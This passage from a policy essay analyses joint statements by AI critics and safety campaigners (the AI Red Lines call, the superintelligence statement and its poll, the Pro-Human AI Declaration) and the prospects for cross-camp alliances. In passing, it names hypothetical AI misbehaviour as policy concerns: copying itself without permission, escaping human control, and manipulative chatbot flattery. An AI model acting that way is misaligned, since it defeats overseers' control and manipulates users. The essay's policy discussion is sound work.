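The leverage depends on the halt becoming law, and a federal law is a long way off. On 1 July the moratorium still had few supporters in Congress (Siegel and Portuondo, 2026, *Data center moratorium still has few takers on Capitol Hill*), though Frank Pallone, the senior Democrat on the House Energy and Commerce Committee, had endorsed it a week earlier (Siegel, 2026, *Pallone calls for national data center moratorium*). The new Democratic majorities could revive the bill in January, but Trump wants more data centres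 and could veto it. For now, states are more likely to impose a halt. Hinojosa's moratorium, if she can impose it, would put pressure on Texas legislators before their session ends in mid-2027, though only to pass laws on water, power, air and property.

Campaigners can also lose their leverage early. Suppose Congress passed a stricter version of BAAJA's cost rules, such as the GRID Act from Hawley and the Connecticut Democrat Richard Blumenthal, which would keep new data centres of 20 megawatts or more off the public grid. Voters angry about their bills would have what they wanted and could reasonably stop campaigning. Those who wanted to slow AI would then have to defend the moratorium without them, before Congress had voted on AI. Writing AI safety conditions into a moratorium from the start, as Sanders and Ocasio-Cortez did, reduces that danger but also gives legislators who care only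 about electricity a reason to vote for something narrower.

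## What have the camps agreed to together, and what did the agreements leave out?

Opponents of data centres can campaign together without agreeing on their reasons. Organisers have also tried to get the camps to agree in writing. Three joint texts, published between September 2025 and March 2026, drew well-known signatories from more than one camp, and each left important questions open.

### The Global Call for AI Red Lines

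The journalist and Nobel laureate Maria Ressa announced the Global Call for AI Red Lines at a United Nations meeting on 22 September 2025. It asks governments to agree on "red lines", uses or behaviours of AI that are too dangerous to permit under any circumstances. It wants the agreement in place by the end of 2026, with "robust enforcement mechanisms". The French Center for AI Safety, The Future Society and the Center for Human-Compatible AI at Berkeley ran the campaign with 20 partners, according to Global Call for AI Red Lines' *Former Heads of State, Nobel Laureates, and Thought Leaders Urge International Agreement* (2025). The campaign's launch release does not identify a funder.

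More than 300 prominent people and 90 organisations have since signed. Signatories focused on extinction risk include Geoffrey Hinton, Yoshua Bengio, Max Tegmark and PauseAI. Kate Crawford, a scholar of AI's social harms, and Beeban Kidron, founder of the children's rights group 5Rights Foundation, also signed. So did OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, Anthropic's head of information security, Jason Clinton, and the Chinese AI developer Z.ai. The signatories featured on the campaign's website, *Global Call for AI Red Lines*, do not include Timnit Gebru, Emily Bender, Tristan Harris or the chief executives of the leading American laboratories.

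People could sign without agreeing on any particular red line. The campaign leaves the definitions to scientists and diplomats, and offers examples that it does not endorse. Some examples would restrict uses of AI, such as mass surveillance or the hidden manipulation of children, while others would restrict behaviours, such as an AI copying itself without permission. Each camp can therefore find an example it wants and ignore the rest.

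The campaign calls red lines "the lowest common denominator on which states can agree". That standard serves deployment-harm advocates poorly, because governments run many of the systems they object to. In its first six months the campaign held six workshops in five countries, and the same six dangers came up each time: weapons of mass destruction, loss of control, cyberattacks, autonomous weapons, mass manipulation and children's safety. The list did not include discrimination, harm to workers or mass surveillance, although mass surveillance is one of the campaign's examples.

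The call demands a working agreement by the end of 2026, but the campaign's suggested steps, a UN resolution or a joint statement by willing governments, would only start negotiations by then.

### The Statement on Superintelligence

The Future of Life Institute published a much narrower text, the *Statement on Superintelligence*, on 22 October 2025. It calls for a prohibition on developing superintelligence until the public strongly supports development and there is "broad scientific consensus" that it will be safe and controllable. By July 2026 the statement had 71,390 signatures, including 5,000 from a petition by the campaign group Ekō.

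Hinton, Bengio and many other extinction-focused researchers signed. Nate Soares would have worded it differently but signed anyway, to avoid quarrelling over small differences. Harris signed from the attention-economy camp. The institute's press release, *Prominent Scientists, Faith Leaders, Policymakers and Artists Call for a Prohibition* (Hardin, 2026), also lists Steve Bannon, President Trump's former strategist, and Susan Rice, President Obama's national security adviser. It lists none of the deployment-harm camp's best-known figures.

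Not all the signatories had extinction in mind. The actor Joseph Gordon-Levitt raised an attention-economy objection, complaining about AI that would "groom our kids" and make fortunes from advertising.

The heads of the leading laboratories did not sign the call for a ban. Altman, Hassabis and Amodei had all signed the 2023 statement on extinction risk, but that statement did not ask for a ban.

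Two prominent supporters of the new statement described what it demands in nearly opposite terms. Tegmark said experts want to ban superintelligence. Stuart Russell, a computer scientist at Berkeley, said the proposal was "not a ban or even a moratorium in the usual sense", only a requirement for adequate safety measures. The text fits both readings because it does not say who would enforce the prohibition, who would judge whether scientists agree, or how close to superintelligence a company may come.

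The policy analyst Dean Ball, who favours regulating large AI developers as companies, criticised this vagueness. Mowshowitz reports the exchange in *New Statement Calls For Not Building Superintelligence For Now*. Ball said any workable version "would not feel nice to sign", because stopping everyone would take a global body with enormous power. The safety condition troubled him most, because he did not see how existing research could continue if developers had to prove a system safe before building it.

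Tegmark replied that people were right to demand a ban on child labour before anyone had defined "child" or "labour". The blogger Scott Alexander argued that a vague statement can show how many people care, and that detailed plans can follow.

Both replies are fair, but a ban on child labour is easier to enforce, because an inspector can usually recognise a child, whereas nobody can reliably tell in advance whether a training run will produce superintelligence. The Sanders–Casar bill, the first serious attempt to write the demand into American law, also supports Ball. It bans "precursor" traits, which by its sponsors' description would cover products already on sale.

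### What the poll asked

The institute released a poll alongside the statement. The consulting firm Bryson Gillette surveyed 2,000 American adults between 29 September and 5 October 2025, with a margin of error of 2.2 points. Of those surveyed, 64% thought superhuman AI should not be developed until it is safe and controllable, or should never be developed.

Bryson Gillette's *Opinions on Advanced AI Development* (2025) gives the description that respondents read. It defined superhuman AI as systems that "significantly exceed the best human performance across virtually all cognitive tasks", such as inventing technologies and designing better AI. It said many researchers believe the step from expert-level to superhuman AI could be quick, "potentially within months or even weeks". It also mentioned "enormous benefits" according to supporters and "extreme risks" according to critics.

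This description is fairly balanced, apart from the sentence about weeks, which probably alarmed some people. Respondents also rated reasons for and against building the technology. For example, 67% thought solving major scientific problems was a good reason to build it, and 66% thought possible human extinction was a good reason not to.

On the main question, 30% said superhuman AI should never be developed, and 34% wanted it developed only after confirmation that people could control it and make it safe, according to Transformer's *Meghan Markle, Steve Bannon and Pope’s AI advisor call for superintelligence ban*. Bryson Gillette classed 16% of adults as ambiguous and another 16% as willing to continue under current conditions. Transformer disclosed that the Future of Life Institute donates to its publisher.

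That is a four-to-one majority for caution, but the institute overstated it. It presented 5% as the share who support the status quo, and Tegmark said that "95% of Americans don't want a race to superintelligence". But according to the Future of Life Institute's *The U.S. Public Wants Regulation (or Prohibition) of Expert‑Level and Superhuman AI* (2025), the 5% were people who wanted development "as quickly as possible". The rest of the willing group, another 11%, preferred normal business processes, which describes the status quo at least as well. Tegmark's 95% also includes everyone who was unsure.

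The main question did not measure support for the statement itself. The answer that 34% chose required confirmation of safety, not "broad scientific consensus", and no answer included public consent as a condition.

Other figures from the poll need more caution, because respondents could support several approaches at once, even incompatible ones, and some people tend to agree with whatever a pollster reads out. Slow, heavily regulated development had 73% support, and an immediate pause until developers could prove safety had 64%. Among people who scored lowest on a test of what AI can already do, a pause was the second most popular approach, yet 39% of that group also supported unrestricted development.

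Of those who scored highest on the same knowledge test, 72% wanted superhuman AI stopped or delayed, compared with 49% of the lowest scorers. So ignorance of what AI can do does not explain the majority's caution.

### The Pro-Human AI Declaration

The third text, the Future of Life Institute's *The Pro-Human AI Declaration* (2026), is the broadest. It contains 33 principles under five headings, including human control, concentrated power and company accountability. The institute brought together religious, conservative, labour and progressive groups, who finished the declaration in New Orleans in late January 2026 and released it on 4 March. According to Hardin's *This is What it Means to be Pro-Human* (2026), the institute also began a separate advertising campaign costing up to $8 million.

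The principles include demands from all three camps. Under one, AI should not cause compulsive use through flattery or emotional attachment. Another would make developers and deployers liable for defects. The declaration also repeats the October statement's call to prohibit superintelligence, but it requires consensus that development "can be done" safely, whereas the October statement required consensus that it "will be done" safely. Scientists could meet the newer requirement by agreeing that a safe method exists, even if they expect careless companies to ignore it.

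More than 900 people and 313 organisations have signed *The Pro-Human AI Declaration*, according to its website. Bengio and Russell signed from the extinction-focused camp and Harris from the attention-economy critics. Meredith Whittaker, president of the messaging service Signal and a longtime critic of the industry's concentrated power, signed from the deployment-harm camp. The broadcaster Glenn Beck, Bannon, the consumer advocate Ralph Nader, evangelical leaders, and actors' and teachers' unions also signed. The launch release does not mention Gebru, Bender or the head of any leading AI laboratory.

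All of them signed a statement that they "agree with the spirit of the following principles", which lets a signatory reject any particular principle. Mustafa Suleyman, a senior AI executive at Microsoft, could therefore sign a text that opposes the race to superintelligence without promising that Microsoft would stay out of it.

The AFL-CIO Tech Institute, part of the largest American union federation, added its own statement. It supported the spirit of the declaration and its five headings, but also demanded stronger collective bargaining rights, protection from harmful AI at work, and copyright protection. It warned against accepting AI adoption as inevitable.

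The 33 principles include none of these additions and do not mention discrimination, the police or the environment, which are central to many deployment-harm campaigns. Nothing published about the drafting shows whether the organisers left these topics out to keep conservatives in the coalition or whether nobody pressed for them. Either way, an advocate for someone like Angela Lipps could sign every principle without securing a rule on face recognition. The September 2026 call for a moratorium, which came mainly from civil society groups, included corporate duties to prevent harm to people and the environment.

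### One demand or a shared programme?

MIRI wants an international ban on superintelligence and would keep the coalition to that single issue. *Keep the Coalition Large*, an essay on the website for Eliezer Yudkowsky and Soares's book about superintelligence, asks supporters not to combine the ban with positions on AI art, military drones or AI in schools. It argues that many people would leave if they had to agree on a long list of other questions first, and it urges anyone who cares about those questions to campaign on them separately.

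MIRI's historical model is the Cold War. Each side saw the other as a terrible threat, but both treated nuclear war as a different kind of danger. They set up a direct line between Washington and Moscow and negotiated treaties against the spread of nuclear weapons while remaining enemies.

The best recent American evidence for this approach is the Senate's 99–1 vote against preemption in 2025, which followed opposition from groups with little else in common.

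However, each of those groups stood to lose something if the provision survived. Someone who doubts that superintelligence is coming has much less to gain from a ban on it. MIRI's neutrality may also look one-sided to a campaigner against police face recognition, who must help with MIRI's cause but would get no help in return.

Others would unite the camps around shared opponents and remedies. They argue that a few companies decide which AI systems to build and release, with little outside control. If those systems are unreliable, their errors harm people, and if they are extremely capable, people may lose control of them. In both cases it would help to slow development, resist hype and let the public oversee the companies. The camps could therefore work together without agreeing on how capable AI will become.

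Much of this argument holds whatever one believes about AI's abilities, but the remedies can depend on those beliefs. If AI is unlikely to become dangerous in itself, its benefits may justify further research, and a legislature should concentrate on harmful uses. A broad alliance can also weaken its members' demands, and members are tempted to hide opinions that their allies find strange.

The joint texts show both approaches. The superintelligence statement made one demand, and the institute could not name a leading deployment-harm advocate among the statement's best-known supporters. The declaration's longer list of demands attracted such advocates, but they agreed to it only in spirit. A shorter list of shared demands, each with a definite rule, could avoid both problems, though it might gather fewer signatures.

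### The case against an alliance

Emily Bender and Alex Hanna reject an alliance with the AI safety community on almost any terms. The notes to *Don't Drink the BAAJA Blast*, a November 2026 episode of their podcast Mystery AI Hype Theater 3000, argue that voters had just rejected AI's boosters and the spread of data centres. The hosts complain that leading Democrats responded by moving closer to the technology industry and to "AI safety" grifters.

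They had made a fuller argument in May, after Senator Sanders hosted a panel on AI's existential threat with Tegmark and David Krueger. In *Bernie Goes Down the X-Risk Rabbithole* (Bender and Hanna, 2026), their guest Nathalie Maréchal, a technology policy researcher, accused Washington progressives of mistaking effective altruists for allies because both oppose the technology industry's right wing. She pointed to the money that effective altruists spend on congressional primaries, fellowships and think tanks.

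Maréchal also objected to the ideas behind the alliance, arguing that talk of a machine that takes over hides the responsibility of the people who build, sell and profit from it. Bender doubted that nuclear treaties were a good model, because in those treaties governments made promises about their own conduct, whereas an AI treaty would commit them to controlling private companies.

That last objection is weak. Under the Montreal Protocol, which the red lines campaign cites as a precedent, governments phased out chemicals that private companies made and sold. The objection about responsibility is stronger against vague warnings than against the demands themselves. A law against building superintelligence would hold the builders responsible, and the declaration calls for criminal penalties for executives whose systems cause catastrophic harm.

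The concern about money is harder to dismiss. The Future of Life Institute organised two of the three texts, commissioned the poll released with one of them and donates to a publisher that covered it. Whoever organises a coalition has a large say in which demands its text includes. The institute's role does not make the demands bad, and signatories can read them for themselves. But groups that distrust the funder have good reason to insist on writing part of the text, or to publish their own conditions as the AFL-CIO Tech Institute did.

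Some progressives suspect that the companies want a slowdown for financial reasons. Wimbish and Dayen (2026), in *Congressional Democrats in Hysterics About Saving the World From AI*, suggest that heavy spending by Anthropic and OpenAI may explain the calls for a slowdown better than concern about safety does, and they want Democrats to use existing laws. A financial motive would be a reason to distrust a slowdown that companies design, but not to reject binding limits, which companies could not lift when their finances improved.

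Other objections are about who the allies are. Janssen (2026) writes in *What Bernie Sanders and Steve Bannon Have in Common* that the backlash against AI is creating "strange bedfellows" across the country. A progressive who signs beside Bannon may lend him respectability while fighting his other aims. Maréchal had just published an article arguing that technology policy is on the front line between fascism and democracy, and urging readers to pick a side. For someone who sees politics that way, agreement about chatbots is a weak reason to share a platform.

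MIRI answers that cooperation on one danger does not require friendship or agreement on other issues. This is persuasive for a vote, because a senator's reasons do not change the effect of the law. It is less persuasive for a lasting organisation, which needs to speak for its members on new questions.

Progressives can also make similar demands without joining such a coalition. In October 2026 the group Guardrails Action warned candidates in a letter that they would face "active, mobilized opposition" unless they committed to AI safety rules (Gold 2026, *Progressive groups lay out AI demands for candidates*). Bannon's followers and Guardrails Action could both pressure a candidate without ever meeting.

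### Demands and camps compared

The table below compares the three camps on nine demands. Each mark records the position of the person, group or text named beside it, not of the whole camp. "Silent" means the text does not address the demand.

| Demand | Attention-economy critics | Deployment-harm advocates | Extinction-focused researchers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Independent safety tests before release | Support: Center for Humane Technology's roadmap | Support: September 2026 moratorium call | Support: Tegmark's proposal for binding standards |
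| Liability for harm | Support: Center for Humane Technology's product liability framework | Support: Gebru, speaking to Democracy Now! | Support: Amodei's November 2026 principles |
| Ban on manipulative chatbot design for children | Support: 5Rights Foundation, in the July 2026 children's statement | Support: Amnesty International, in the same statement | Support in spirit: Bengio, in *The Pro-Human AI Declaration* |
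| Prohibition on superintelligence until it is safe | Support: Harris, in the *Statement on Superintelligence* | Support in spirit: Whittaker, in *The Pro-Human AI Declaration*. Oppose the case for it: Bender and Hanna | Support: Soares, in the *Statement on Superintelligence* |
| Immediate halt to training stronger models | Silent: *The Pro-Human AI Declaration*, which Harris signed | Support: September 2026 moratorium call | Support: PauseAI. Oppose: Amodei |
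| Ban on police face recognition | Silent: *The Pro-Human AI Declaration* | Support: Electronic Frontier Foundation | Silent: *Keep the Coalition Large* |
| Federal protections for workers | Silent: *The Pro-Human AI Declaration* | Support: unions' 2026 letter to Congress | Support: Future of Life Institute, which signed the same letter |
| Open publication of model weights | Silent: *The Pro-Human AI Declaration* | Support: Raji, in Mozilla's 2023 statement | Oppose for the most dangerous models: Seger and colleagues' 2023 report |
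| Federal preemption of state AI laws | Oppose: Common Sense Media, on the 2025 ban | Oppose: unions' 2026 letter to Congress | Oppose: Alliance for Secure AI, on the June 2026 draft |

### Which demands could carry all three?

Independent testing before release is the most promising shared demand, because each camp could add tests for the harms it knows best. The declaration already proposes testing chatbots for increased suicidal thoughts and worsening mental illness. A law could add tests for racial bias and attempts to escape human control, and assign them to different experts. The camps would still have to decide who may fail a model and what happens when it passes only some of the tests. Extinction-focused researchers would also need the tests to begin before internal use, and the other camps would give up little by agreeing to that.

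All three camps could also support liability, though extinction-focused researchers would gain the least from it. Rules against manipulative design for children are popular and already have sponsors in both parties, but they would do little for adults whom police or employers misjudge. The camps have already united once to oppose broad preemption, but blocking it only preserves state laws and adds no protection where none exists.

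A ban on superintelligence is the most difficult case. Mowshowitz points out that many critics of the October statement do not expect superintelligence within the next few years, so on their view a reasonable ban would hardly affect AI development for now. Advocates who think the technology is a marketing fantasy could support the ban on the same grounds. They would probably object that a law against superintelligence would lead the public to believe the companies' boasts, and so help sell the products these advocates want restrained. Supporters could partly address this objection by putting the ban in the same bill as liability and independent tests, which would be useful even to people who never believe in superintelligence.
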